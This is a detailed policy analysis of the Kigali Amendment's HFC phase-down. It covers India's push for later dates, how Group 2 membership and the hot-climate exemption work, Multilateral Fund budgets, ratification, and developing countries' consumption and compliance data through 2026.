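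China had described the two baselines as a choice for each country, but the parties' decision names the ten countries in Group 2. This dealt with Canada's objection, since every delegation could see which countries were in each group before agreeing. It also means a Group 1 country whose HFC use grows faster than expected cannot move itself into Group 2.

Delegates started reading through the draft amendment at one o'clock on Saturday morning and adopted it at 6:54.

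### Why India wanted later dates

India argued mainly that it still used very few HFCs. Down To Earth cited a 2014 study by the consultancy IHS Chemicals, which put yearly use per head at 17 grams in India, an average of 40 in developing countries, 117 in China and about 470 in developed countries. An early baseline would have fixed India's limit before most Indian households had bought an air conditioner. India's environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, told the meeting that his country produced only about 2 per cent of the world's HFC emissions.

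These figures also support separating India from China. The magazine put China's total consumption at about 20 times India's in CO2-equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with the figures per head. The two countries had similar populations, so China's use by weight would have been only about seven times India's. Both figures can be right only if the average tonne of HFC in China would warm the climate nearly three times as much as the average tonne in India. But even a sevenfold difference is large for two countries that the treaty had always treated alike.

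The second argument was about the cost of substitutes. India wanted to tie developing countries' baseline to the point when developed countries had cut their HFCs to 30 per cent. It reasoned that by then manufacturers would have improved the alternatives and would be making them on a large scale. TEAP's experts gave this some support, telling the meeting that hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of refrigerants, cost more than HFCs or HCFCs but that their prices would very probably fall.

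Whether waiting saves money depends on how fast prices fall compared with how fast HFC use grows. If use grows by 10 per cent a year, a country has 46 per cent more to convert after four years, so the cost of converting each unit has to fall by nearly a third to keep the total bill the same. TEAP's estimates suggest that waiting would cost more, at least for the Fund. India may have seen this differently because it was not sure the Fund would pay. In Vienna its delegate pointed out that the Fund had spent far less in its whole history than an HFC phase-down was expected to cost.

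Patents were a third concern. A few companies owned the rights to the new refrigerants, and the Centre for Science and Environment's *Vienna climate meet sets the stage for a deal on HFC phase-down* (2016) warned that an environmental treaty could give them a monopoly. Dave listed intellectual property among seven issues the parties still had to resolve.

Patents mattered to India, but there is little evidence for the common explanation that it sought a later freeze so that these patents would expire first. A later freeze would certainly have helped with that, but in the talks India asked for money to pay for patents. In Vienna it made sure that the agreement on funding covered patents on both the manufacture and the use of substitutes, and the final decision lists patent costs and royalties among those the Fund may pay. On the last morning, India also asked for the text to state that HFOs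 would not be controlled, although Down To Earth had reported that most developing countries wanted to control them.

India offered to move its baseline to 2024–2026 if developed countries cut their HFCs by 70 per cent by 2027 and provided more money and technology. It also wanted six years between its baseline and its freeze, as developed countries had, and developing countries wanted developed countries to leave HCFCs out of their baselines. India got little of what it wanted on dates and baselines. Developed countries are due to make the 70 per cent cut in 2029 and may add at least 15 per cent of their HCFC baseline to their HFC baseline, and India has two years between its baseline and its freeze. It did get the first cut it had offered, 10 per cent in 2032. That is three years after developed countries' 70 per cent cut, so India will still be able to see how the substitutes perform and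 what they cost before it has to make any cuts.

The Ozone Secretariat later explained Group 2 by saying that some alternatives work less well in very hot places. Gulf states did raise this concern in Kigali, where the United Arab Emirates said that suitable alternatives for hot countries were hard to find and that it would need help. But the parties had already agreed in principle on a separate exemption for such countries, and when China defended the two baselines, it cited diverse national circumstances in general. Heat probably helps explain why the Gulf states wanted late dates, but it explains less about why India asked for a freeze three years later than theirs.

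### The case for earlier dates

Some of the strongest arguments against India's dates came from other developing countries. Burkina Faso and Mexico complained that India's proposal would let HFC use grow exponentially. In India, the Centre for Science and Environment called the proposal the least ambitious of the six positions in Vienna.

Mexico argued that late dates would harm the countries that got them, because manufacturers in developed countries would move on to new technology and developing countries would fall further behind the longer they waited. Switzerland made a similar point about exports. If developed countries stopped buying equipment that used HFCs, factories in developing countries would either lose those customers or have to convert before their own limits entitled them to help from the Fund. This argument applies best to countries that export a lot of equipment, such as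 China, and less to manufacturers that sell mainly to Indian households.

Donors also offered money for early action. The United States said in Vienna that early funding would accompany early start dates. In September 2016 philanthropic organisations and other donors pledged $80 million to help countries carry out an ambitious amendment and improve energy efficiency. This money could make an early freeze attractive to a small country that used few HFCs. It was a much weaker incentive for India, whose proposal implied costs of billions of dollars for developing countries as a whole.

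Arias Cañete argued that falling prices were a reason to accept limits soon. He said the EU had already begun to cut its HFC use, which would give companies a reason to develop alternatives that other countries could use when their turn came. He compared this with renewable energy, whose cost had fallen by 80 per cent. India and the EU therefore agreed that developed countries should go first and bring prices down, but they disagreed about how long prices would take to fall, which nobody in Kigali could know.

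Supporters of early action kept pursuing their dates after the amendment passed. Minutes after its adoption, Micronesia announced a declaration that other countries could sign. It calls on all parties to act early, from 2021 if they can, and asks developed countries to help, including with money. The Marshall Islands, Fiji, Mexico, Costa Rica, Chile, Colombia, Morocco and Burkina Faso spoke in support. In July, most developing countries had wanted a freeze in 2021, and the declaration let them pursue it voluntarily without asking for a third group.

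## Group membership, the hot-climate exemption and permitted delays

The parties named the ten Group 2 countries in 2016, and no test of heat, income or growth determines which developing countries get the later schedule. The parties also agreed on a temperature test that year, but for a separate exemption covering certain air conditioners. Most of the countries that pass this test are in Group 1, and India, the best-known member of Group 2, does not pass it.

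### Placement by decision

Every Article 5 party follows the Group 1 schedule unless the parties decide otherwise. Under a separate clause in the Ozone Secretariat's text of the amendment, "the Parties may decide" that a developing country is entitled to use the later Group 2 schedule. The clause names no country, sets no conditions and has no deadline. Decision XXVIII/2 lists the countries, along with the five ex-Soviet states that have easier developed-country terms. The amendment has similar clauses for those five states.

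The schedules are part of the treaty, so the parties can change them only by an adjustment or an amendment. The list of countries was set by a decision, so a later meeting could add a country by another decision, and no parliament would have to ratify it. In practice this would need consensus, since the parties have never voted on anything. It is less clear whether they could remove a country against its will, because the amendment has no procedure for that.

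The clause on later dates is also separate from the two clauses on later baseline years, one for consumption and one for production. The parties applied all three to all ten countries, but the wording would have let them apply only some. For example, they could have given a country the later 2028 freeze with the earlier 2020–2022 baseline. That would have been a real middle option for a country whose HFC use was growing quickly, because such a country gains more from the later baseline years than from the later dates.

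The amendment's clause on hot climates allows an exemption "based on criteria decided by the Parties", so the parties had to agree on a test before any country could use the exemption. The clause on Group 2, written by the same negotiators, has no such requirement.

### The hot-climate exemption

Heat makes it harder to replace HFCs in air conditioners. In the *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, three working-group co-chairs, Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni (2024), explain that air conditioners lose cooling capacity and efficiency as the outdoor temperature rises. The same room may therefore need a larger machine in a hot country, and larger machines usually hold more refrigerant. Many substitutes that warm the climate less are flammable, and safety standards limit how much flammable gas a machine may contain for a given room size. The amount needed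 in a hot climate can therefore exceed the limit, even if the same substitute works well in a mild one.

In *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption* (March 2016), Seidel, Huang and Andersen called the availability of proven substitutes for hot conditions a critical concern and discussed a time-limited exemption. The parties agreed on one in principle the next month. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, that agreement defined high ambient temperature. Negotiators therefore had a working definition of a hot country six months before anyone formally proposed two groups of developing countries.

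Under the final test, given in the Ozone Secretariat's text of Decision XXVIII/2, a country passes if its peak monthly average temperature is above 35°C for at least two months a year, averaged over ten consecutive years. A country with three such months in each of five years and one in each of the other five would average two and pass. The monthly figure is an average of daily highs over the whole country, so a large country can fail even if some of its regions are extremely hot.

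A country that passes can use the exemption on these terms:

- It must notify the Secretariat at least one year before its freeze. Group 1 countries had until 1 January 2023, and Group 2 countries have until 1 January 2027. The country does not have to justify a quantity.
- The exemption covers three types of equipment: multi-split air conditioners, in which one outdoor unit serves several indoor ones, ducted split air conditioners, and ducted packaged units for commercial buildings. Refrigerators, car air conditioners and ordinary single-room units do not qualify.
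- It starts on the freeze date and lasts four years. A country that wants to keep it must give notice again every four years, and the parties review whether to extend it for each type of equipment.
- The country reports its production and consumption for exempted equipment separately from the rest of its HFCs.
- TEAP and outside experts on hot climates assess the substitutes every four years, beginning four years after the freeze. They can recommend that the parties add equipment to the list or remove it.
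- The Multilateral Fund does not pay to replace exempted HFCs for as long as the exemption applies to them.

HFCs for the listed equipment do not count towards the country's limit during this time. Under the treaty, the parties can also grant essential-use and critical-use exemptions for particular uses that lack substitutes. An earlier proposal (Ozone Secretariat copy) already kept the hot-climate exemption separate from these.

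The funding rule gives countries a reason not to use the exemption, because a country can't get help replacing HFCs in this equipment while it uses the exemption to keep them. The United Arab Emirates gives up no funding by using the exemption, since according to Carvalho and colleagues it receives no money from the Fund anyway. A poorer country such as Niger could lose funding that it needs more.

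It is uncertain how much hot countries still need the exemption. In 2024 TEAP's working group found growing use of HFC-32, which is only mildly flammable, and similar refrigerants in some Group 2 countries, including in large ducted and multi-split systems. But when Bahrain asked in July 2026 how variable refrigerant flow systems, an advanced kind of multi-split, perform in very hot countries, the Protocol's refrigeration experts replied that they had no evidence (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties*, 2026).

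### Leeway on HCFCs in 2025 and 2026

Decision XXVIII/2 also gave hot countries some leeway on the older HCFC limits. Developing countries' HCFC limit halved in 2025. A hot country without a good substitute for HCFC-22 might have faced the double conversion that Saudi Arabia had warned about in Vienna.

For 2025 and 2026, the parties agreed to put off considering whether a country operating under the hot-climate exemption had broken its HCFC limit, provided that the excess came from HCFC-22 for the three exempted types of equipment. The country must keep to the HCFC schedule in all other sectors and formally ask for the deferral. Its limit stays the same, so a country that exceeds it is still in breach, but the Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches, does not take up the case in those years.

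Group 2 countries may not have been able to use this. Nine of them are on the decision's list of hot countries, but their hot-climate exemption begins only in 2028, so on a strict reading they were not yet operating under it in 2025.

The parties also agreed to consider, by 2026, whether to extend the deferral for two more years. Judging by the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), their November 2026 agenda had no separate item on the extension. Perhaps few countries needed one. TEAP's working group reported in 2024 that developing countries had already significantly reduced their use of HCFC refrigerants, and that some Group 2 countries were ahead of the treaty's HCFC targets.

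### Heat and group membership

People often describe Group 2 as the group of hot countries. *The Kigali HFC Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a summary on an industry website, defines it as developing countries with a high ambient temperature, and the Ozone Secretariat's explanation of the group also refers to heat. This description can be checked against an appendix to Decision XXVIII/2, which lists the 34 countries eligible for the hot-climate exemption. The table compares that list with the groups, counting the 147 developing countries that belonged to the Protocol in 2016.

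| | On the list of hot countries | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 9 | 1 (India) |
| Group 1 | 25 | 112 |

Nine of the ten Group 2 countries are on the hot-climate exemption list, compared with fewer than one in five Group 1 countries. But temperature alone would be a poor guide to a country's group, because almost three-quarters of the listed countries are in Group 1, including Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan, Mali and Jordan.

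India is an awkward exception to the heat explanation because it uses far more HFC than its neighbours. Carvalho and colleagues list consumption data between 2019 and 2022 for three Group 2 countries, of which only India fails the temperature test. India's highest yearly figure was about 57 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, compared with 9.5 million for Pakistan and 2.2 million for Oman.

One defence of the heat explanation is that the test may be too crude for a country as large and varied as India. TEAP's working group noted that parts of India have very high temperatures and need equipment that can cope with them. It also described all ten countries as lying in a region with a similar climate. A test based on where people live or where they install air conditioners might have put India on the list. But such a test would not explain why the 25 hot countries in Group 1 got the earlier dates.

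The negotiating positions of those 25 countries better explain their group membership. All but three are African, and the African Group had wanted a freeze in 2021. Burkina Faso, which had argued against India's late dates, is on the list of hot countries. These governments may have thought the exemption was enough to deal with the heat, or cared more about early funding and the climate.

The freeze date a country requested in July 2016 predicts its group better than its temperature does. All eight countries in the July chart that wanted a freeze in 2028 or later are in Group 2, and the only other Group 2 country in the chart is Pakistan. Heat may have influenced some of these requests, but the parties did not require any country to prove that it had.

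The exemption also weakens the argument that Group 2 needed later dates because of heat. The nine hot countries in Group 2 get four more years before their freeze, and from 2028 they can also leave HFCs for the listed air conditioners out of their limits. Egypt, which has the same problem with the same equipment, gets the exemption but not the extra years.

### The possible two-year delay for Group 2

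The parties could still let Group 2 countries comply with the 2028 freeze two years late. In Decision XXVIII/2 they asked TEAP to review the available technology four or five years before the freeze so that they could consider this delay. It would allow for growth "above a certain threshold in relevant sectors", but the parties did not set the threshold or name the sectors.

A two-year delay would add little to a country's total allowance. In the earlier worked example, a Group 2 country whose HFC use grows by 10 per cent a year has a baseline of 187.5 units. It may consume 375 units across 2028 and 2029 with the freeze in force, and would consume about 450 without it. The extra 75 units are only about 2 per cent of what it may consume up to 2050. However, by 2029 the country would be using 236 units a year, so a freeze in 2030 would force it to cut consumption by a fifth at once. A freeze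 in 2028 would require a cut of only about 4 per cent. The country would also have just two years between the delayed freeze and the 2032 cut. Unless the parties moved the later steps too, its industry would have more time now but a much harder adjustment afterwards.

TEAP presented its review in Montreal in July 2024. The working group had twelve experts, including one from India but none from the other nine countries. It concentrated on refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps, which account for about 80 per cent of HFC consumption, and judged the substitutes by six criteria the parties had agreed in an earlier decision.

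The working group found nothing about commercial availability, environmental soundness or cost that set Group 2 apart from other developing countries. It did find problems with safety in dense cities and with servicing, but neither was specific to Group 2. Some developing countries had not adopted international safety standards or had not made them mandatory, and all developing countries may need to train and certify service technicians.

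The only criterion that distinguished Group 2 was whether a refrigerant was technically proven. Even here, the working group thought manufacturers could build systems with refrigerants already proven in developed countries, but that local companies or customers in Group 2 might be reluctant to accept them. It suggested that safety tests, regulations, spare parts or training might be lacking, or that people might worry about flammable or toxic gases. Most of these problems have little to do with heat, and governments can work on most of them.

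The working group also gave examples of substitutes already in use. Most Group 2 countries widely used isobutane, a hydrocarbon with very little warming effect, in household refrigerators. Small split air conditioners with HFC-32 were spreading in some of these countries. Refrigerated trucks and very cold vaccine freezers were harder to convert, but that was also true elsewhere, and they use relatively little HFC.

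These findings offer little support for a delay on technical grounds. They don't settle whether a delay is justified, because the decision's stated reason for one was growth, and TEAP did not measure growth against any threshold. It also did not study individual national markets or judge whether Group 2 countries could meet a particular limit by a particular date. It left any change to the schedule to the parties.

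TEAP's consumption figures suggest that growth varied widely within the group. India's consumption rose by 37 per cent between the two years for which TEAP had data, and Pakistan's by 27 per cent. Oman's rose by only 5 per cent between 2019 and 2022. The pandemic may have lowered some of the earlier figures and exaggerated the increases. Still, a threshold based on growth might have allowed a delay for India and Pakistan but not for Oman. The decision does not distinguish between them and refers only to a deferral for Group 2 countries.

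The parties do not appear to have acted on the review. In October 2026 the Ozone Secretariat still gave 2028 as the start of Group 2's limits, and the November agenda had no separate item on a delay. The parties were also under less pressure to decide in 2024 than the drafters of the decision might have expected. When TEAP presented its findings, only three of Group 2's ten members had ratified the amendment (India, the United Arab Emirates and, just a week earlier, Bahrain), so the other seven had no binding freeze to postpone.

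### Azerbaijan's request to change schedules

Azerbaijan has twice made a late request for easier terms. It is a developed (non-Article 5) party under the treaty and was not among the five ex-Soviet states given an easier schedule in 2016. It asked for that schedule in 2019, before ratifying the amendment, and evidently did not get it. The amendment took effect for Azerbaijan on 22 February 2026, and the country asked again that July.

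Its proposal, published as UNEP's *Draft decision on consideration of the implementation of paragraphs 2 and 4* (2026), has a single operative sentence, which would "confirm" that the ex-Soviet schedule applies to Azerbaijan. The draft notes that the phase-down was already under way when the amendment took effect there and refers to national circumstances, but it gives no figures on HFC use. Azerbaijan's delegate told the meeting in Bangkok that the country still had to establish its baseline, set up regulations and work out the order in which to introduce controls.

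Joining late creates real difficulties for a country. The schedules use fixed calendar dates, so a new member starts at the limit already in force. For Azerbaijan, a late joiner on the main developed-country schedule, the first limit is 60 per cent of its baseline. Azerbaijan must also work out its HFC consumption in 2011 to 2013, more than a decade ago. However, it had no HFC limits from 2019 to 2025, while countries that joined at the start were already making cuts.

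Switching to the easier schedule in 2026 would help Azerbaijan only modestly. For the developed country in the earlier example, the switch would raise the limit by about 12 per cent in each of the first three years. From 2026 to 2050, that country could consume about 6 per cent more in total, compared with 11 per cent more if it had been on the easier schedule from the start.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which already have the easier schedule, supported the request, as did Bahrain. Canada, the United States and the EU were willing to discuss it but asked for the reasons, the data and the practical difference it would make. Canada also pointed out that the developed countries' two schedules had been based on how countries identified themselves at the time, not on objective criteria, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

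Canada's point could support either side. If countries had to put themselves forward in 2016, Azerbaijan missed its chance. But if no objective test separated Russia or Kazakhstan from other developed countries, it is hard to explain why Azerbaijan should have to provide data that they did not. The amendment's clause on the ex-Soviet schedule, like the one on Group 2, has no deadline, so the parties could still approve Azerbaijan's request, but the amendment gives them no grounds for judging it. Canada was speaking only about developed countries, although China had similarly described the developing countries' two baselines as a choice for each country.

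In a request on the same November agenda, the State of Palestine asks the parties to recognise it as an Article 5 party, which would let it seek help from the Multilateral Fund. The request shows how a test can change the discussion, because Article 5 has a numerical limit on consumption per head and the parties therefore know what data to ask for. They have discussed with the Palestinian delegation how to submit it. Even so, the parties were still considering the proposal more than a year after the delegation introduced it in July 2025.

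In July 2026 the parties agreed to consider Azerbaijan's request again at their November meeting in Kigali. That meeting adopted 22 decisions, but the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the main outcomes does not mention Azerbaijan, so it is unclear whether the country got the easier schedule.

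## Funding, trade limits and the record to 2026

The two groups have different dates, but the same fund pays for their conversions, and the same ban on trade with non-parties will apply to both. By late 2026, Group 1 had been under its freeze for nearly three years. Group 2 was still in the years that will set its baseline, so most of the evidence on how the developing-country schedules work comes from Group 1.

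### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund pays costs that a developing country has only because of the treaty. It can pay for the new filling equipment and safety training an air-conditioner factory needs to use a different refrigerant, but not for an expansion the owner was planning anyway. Developed countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments, which depends largely on national income. By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

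In 2016 India insisted that the Fund should not treat the two groups differently, and Russia wanted contributions to be voluntary. India seems to have succeeded on the rates. In its July 2026 presentation to the parties, TEAP used the same cost rates for both groups, such as $13.60 per kilogram of HFC for factories making home air conditioners and $5.10 for servicing. At the first rate, a factory that uses 50,000 kilograms a year would qualify for up to $680,000.

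The two groups are funded at the same rates, but other terms differ. The Fund's cut-off for new factory capacity depends on a group's baseline years, so a production line that opened in 2022 is eligible in India (Group 2) but not in Brazil (Group 1). But Group 2 may wait longer for its money, because one of the two payment schedules TEAP offered gives Group 2 countries without an approved plan nothing for their first cuts until 2030.

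A country usually applies for HFC money with a Kigali HFC Implementation Plan, which sets yearly limits and lists the projects needed to meet them. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The plans pay for import controls, safety standards and technician training as well as factory conversions. Oman, a Group 2 country, has submitted a plan, although it has no official baseline yet.

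HFC projects have been cheap so far. According to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the Fund had approved $102.5 million by the end of 2024 to remove about 18 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in consumption, or a little under $6 a tonne (EIA, 2025). A converted factory keeps avoiding HFC use every year, so if the effect lasts 20 years, the cost is below 30 cents per tonne avoided, within the range that TEAP estimated in 2016. But the Fund has mostly paid for preparation and early steps, and later conversions may cost more.

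The Fund's rules can also favour countries that made the old chemicals. Nigeria wanted a study of whether it could produce hydrocarbon refrigerants, which barely warm the climate. The Fund's secretariat replied that only the budget for chemical producers could cover this, and that Nigeria had never produced HCFCs or HFCs. Nigeria's plan went ahead without the study. A later briefing, EIA (2026), argues that this keeps countries that never made the old chemicals dependent on imports.

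### Trade with countries outside the amendment

The amendment will ban parties from trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted it, starting on 1 January 2033 (Article IV, paragraph 2). The parties can exempt such a country if they find that it keeps to the same limits and reports its data.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) describes an accounting rule that starts on the same day. From 2033, a country can no longer subtract HFCs sold to non-parties when it calculates its consumption. If a country makes 100 tonnes and sells 50 to a non-party, its consumption would then be 100 tonnes, not 50, so any such sale would count against the exporter's allowance.

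This is late compared with the rules on HCFCs. For developing countries, the ban on trading HCFCs with non-parties took effect on 1 January 2013, at the start of the year their freeze began. The HFC ban comes nine years after Group 1's freeze and five years after Group 2's. Until 2033, a developing country outside the amendment can buy HFCs freely and has no limit on how much it uses. After that, it would struggle to get refrigerant for the machines it already has, since nearly all likely suppliers are parties.

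### Ratification

The amendment had 176 ratifications by November 2026. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* lists Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among the countries that joined in 2025. Seven Group 2 countries have now ratified, up from three in mid-2024. Iran, Iraq and Qatar still have not, according to allAfrica.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have not ratified either, although both got the easier developed-country schedule. In all, 5 of the 15 countries that received special terms in 2016 have not ratified, compared with 17 of the other 183 parties. Easier terms did not guarantee ratification, but this comparison does not show that they failed, because negotiators gave them to the countries that were most reluctant.

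For now, the three Group 2 countries lose little by waiting. They would have no HFC limit before 2028 even if they joined now, and the trade ban is more than six years away. But joining late would give them the same data problem as Azerbaijan. If Iran joined in 2030, it would need reliable figures for its HFC use in 2024 to 2026, which it currently has no duty to report.

### Consumption since 2022

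World consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries it peaked in 2022, two years before Group 1's freeze and seven years before its first cut, and the Ozone Secretariat calls this a significant achievement.

World HFC consumption in 2024 was about 1,549 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, according to official data. Developing countries consumed 1,247 million tonnes, or four-fifths. Developed countries consumed 302 million tonnes, which was 53 per cent below their baselines. Most of them were required to be 40 per cent below.

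The two peaks are a year apart, which implies that developed countries' consumption rose in 2023. Their limit fell from 90 to 60 per cent of the baseline in January 2024, so importers may have stocked up just before. Companies in developing countries may also have built up stocks, in their case to secure a larger allowance, since 2022 was the last of Group 1's baseline years. Consumption would then fall straight after the baseline years, but it would also fall if manufacturers were switching to refrigerants that count for less. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and one or two years of decline are too few to establish a trend. Brazil's consumption, for example, fell to 44 million tonnes in 2024 and then rose to 57 million in 2025.

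### Compliance with the freeze

The Secretariat reports that almost all Group 1 parties met the 2024 freeze. The exceptions are mostly small countries. At the end of August 2026, Cabo Verde and Guinea still had to explain why they had exceeded their 2024 limits, Cabo Verde by 180 per cent and Guinea by 2 per cent. Of the developing countries that had reported for 2025 by then, Mali, Mongolia and Samoa were over their HFC limits. Their combined excess was about 1.2 million tonnes, or 0.1 per cent of what developing countries consumed in 2024.

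Many apparent breaches turn out to be mistakes in the data. In late 2025 EIA counted 14 countries whose latest figures were above their baselines, though some of those figures were from 2023, before the freeze. Several countries have since corrected their figures. Uganda revised its reported 2024 consumption from 94,318 to 35,728 tonnes, below its limit of 39,432. Eritrea's corrected figure is 4 tonnes below its limit.

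Other countries say their baseline is wrong. Mali has asked to raise its reported HFC use for 2020 to 2022 more than tenfold. If the parties agree, its baseline will rise from 0.40 million to about 1.49 million tonnes. Mali reported 1.57 million tonnes for 2025, so it would still exceed its limit, but by 5 per cent instead of nearly 300 per cent.

The parties see only what governments report, but scientists measure more HFC-23 in the air than reported emissions can account for. EIA notes that Argentina, China, India and Mexico all generated HFC-23 in 2024, but only China reported releasing any. Even plants with the best controls leak some, so EIA doubts the other three countries' reports of zero emissions. India's later schedule does not delay its duty to destroy the gas. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily,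 but they did not settle where the unexplained emissions come from.

### Why a freeze can allow growth

A country can meet the freeze while its HFC use keeps growing, because its baseline may be well above what it used. EIA's 2026 briefing examined the 84 national plans that the Fund had approved by then. In 69 of them, or 82 per cent, the 2029 limit is higher than the country's average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022. Even after the first 10 per cent cut, these countries could use more HFCs in 2029 than they did before the freeze.

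The reason is that the formula adds an HCFC share to the baseline. Suppose a country used 80 units of HFCs a year in 2020 to 2022 and the formula adds 20 units for HCFCs. Its baseline is 100 units and its 2029 limit is 90, so it can meet the 10 per cent cut while using 12.5 per cent more HFCs than before. Whenever HCFCs make up more than a tenth of the baseline, a country can meet the 2029 limit and still use more HFCs than it did in 2020 to 2022.

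The table shows six of the plans that countries submitted in December 2025 and June 2026, with amounts in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| | HCFC share of baseline | Average HFC use, 2020–2022 | Baseline | HFC use in 2024 | Proposed 2029 limit | 2029 limit compared with 2020–2022 use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 60% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 | +114% |
| South Africa | 37% | 8.7 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 | +36% |
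| Brazil | 27% | 53.5 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 65.6 | +23% |
| Thailand | 27% | 43.0 | 59.3 | 32.7 | 47.4 | +10% |
| Nigeria | 23% | 19.3 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 20.8 | +8% |
| Uganda | 8% | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.035 | −2% |

Thailand proposes to cut its HFC use to 20 per cent below its baseline by 2029, twice the cut the treaty requires, and could still use 45 per cent more than it did in 2024. Nigeria and Botswana, by contrast, were already close to their baselines in 2024, so their plans would require cuts from that level, even though the 2029 limits are above their use in 2020 to 2022.

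Developing countries as a whole also have a large surplus. Their 2024 consumption was 316 million tonnes (20 per cent) below the combined baselines. The consumption figure includes Group 2 countries, but the baselines cover only Group 1 because Group 2 does not have any yet, so Group 1's unused allowance must be larger than 316 million tonnes a year.

Some of this room is legitimate, since HCFC users still need replacements. But the formula adds 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline, while EIA estimates that countries were using only 41 per cent of it in 2020 to 2022. EIA's figure is probably too low, because it averages three yearly percentages, and those for 2021 and 2022 rely on early data from countries that account for less than half of the total HCFC baseline. The figure for 2020, which covers all 147 countries, is 49 per cent, still well below 65.

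Countries with high limits will not necessarily use all of them. Five of the eleven Group 1 countries that submitted plans in December 2025 had used less HFC in 2024 than in their baseline years, although all eleven predicted growth, most commonly by 3 to 6 per cent a year. A limit far above actual use gives companies no reason to change and makes the Fund's results hard to judge. EIA quotes the Fund's secretariat as saying that, measured against recent consumption, almost all the approved plans would have a "climate disbenefit". The secretariat argues that this comparison ignores the growth that the plans prevent, which is a fair defence only if the predicted growth is realistic.

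### The pandemic and the baseline years

Group 1's baseline years were 2020 to 2022, when lockdowns closed hotels and factories and disrupted shipping. A country that bought less refrigerant than usual in those years got a lower baseline. If a country that normally used 100 units bought only 80 in 2020, its baseline fell by 6.7 units and its total allowance up to 2050 fell by about 117 units. A country that restocked heavily in 2022 may have gained instead.

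The pandemic probably disadvantaged island states that depend on tourism, among others. Saint Lucia exceeded its 2024 limit by 25 per cent, and the parties have put off judging it until its 2026 data are available. The pandemic's overall effect is difficult to measure because reporting errors are sometimes much larger. Belize, for example, originally reported 1.14 million tonnes for 2021 and now says the correct figure was 0.11 million.

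For most large countries, the pandemic probably lowered the baseline by less than the HCFC share raised it. For the two effects to be equal in Brazil, its average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 would have had to be about 36 per cent higher without the pandemic. Group 2's baseline years came after the lockdowns, an advantage that nobody could have planned in 2016.

### Group 2's baseline years

Group 2's baseline years end on 31 December 2026. Its members have not yet had to meet any HFC limits, so nobody can say whether the later schedule works. The table gives the 2025 figures for the five members that had reported HFC data by the end of August 2026. The last column compares each country's remaining HCFC use with the 65 per cent that the formula will add.

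| | HFC consumption in 2025 (Mt CO2e) | HFC consumption per head (tonnes CO2e) | HCFC use as a share of HCFC baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 30.1 | 0.88 | 28% |
| Pakistan | 12.5 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Kuwait | 3.8 | 0.76 | 31% |
| Bahrain | 2.0 | 1.24 | 26% |
| Oman | 1.8 | 0.34 | 19% |

All five will get credit for at least twice as much HCFC as they used in 2025, so Group 2 is likely to have surplus allowances too.

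It is less clear whether Group 2's HFC use grew faster once the baseline years began. Pakistan's 2025 figure is about 31 per cent above its highest in TEAP's data for 2019 to 2022, but Oman's is about 17 per cent below its highest. EIA's comparisons imply that India consumed at most about 80 million tonnes in 2024, which would be up to 40 per cent more than the peak of 57 million in TEAP's earlier data. But India's use had already risen by 37 per cent between the two earlier years for which TEAP had data, so rapid growth there began before the baseline years. Growth in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain can't be measured from a single figure for 2025.

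The United Arab Emirates reported 149 million tonnes for 2024, more than any other developing country except China and over 20 per cent more than India and Brazil combined. It has about 11 million people, so this is more than 13 tonnes a head, about ten times Bahrain's level. Local air conditioning can hardly explain that much. The country is a trading hub, and gas stored there for re-export counts as consumption until it leaves. Companies may also be stockpiling gas to sell after 2028, or the figure may be wrong, as Belize's was.

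Whatever its cause, the figure falls in a baseline year, so it will add about 50 million tonnes to the country's baseline if it stands. Under Group 2's percentages, that would allow about 825 million tonnes of extra consumption between 2028 and 2050. No Group 2 baseline is final yet, so the parties can still question the data.

### Money for 2027 to 2029

In November 2026 the parties set the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The table compares this budget with the previous one and with TEAP's latest estimate, reported by allAfrica, of what countries need.

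| US$ million | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 526 | 360 |
| Carried over, with interest | 439 | 335 |
| Total budget | 965 | 695 |
| TEAP's estimate of need | – | 1,230–1,692 |

The new contributions are the smallest since the Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, even before adjusting for inflation. The total is still the second largest ever because so much money was left over. It covers 41 to 57 per cent of TEAP's estimate.

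Donors reply that earlier money went unspent, and the accounts support this. Until 2023 the Fund never carried more than $76 million into a new three-year budget, but it carried $429 million into the one starting in 2024 and will carry $335 million into the one starting in 2027. Such large balances make it hard to ask for record contributions. EIA drew the opposite conclusion in 2025, calling the underspending a missed opportunity and urging the Fund to approve more ambitious projects.

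TEAP may also have overestimated the funding needed. Its model counts the HCFC share of each baseline as real consumption that the Fund must pay to remove, so the surplus allowances raise the estimated cost as well as the limits. TEAP also assumed that every remaining developing country would ratify by 2029. However, it lowered its estimate by leaving out some management costs and making a deduction for foreign-owned factories. Including those costs and removing the deduction could add about 15 per cent.

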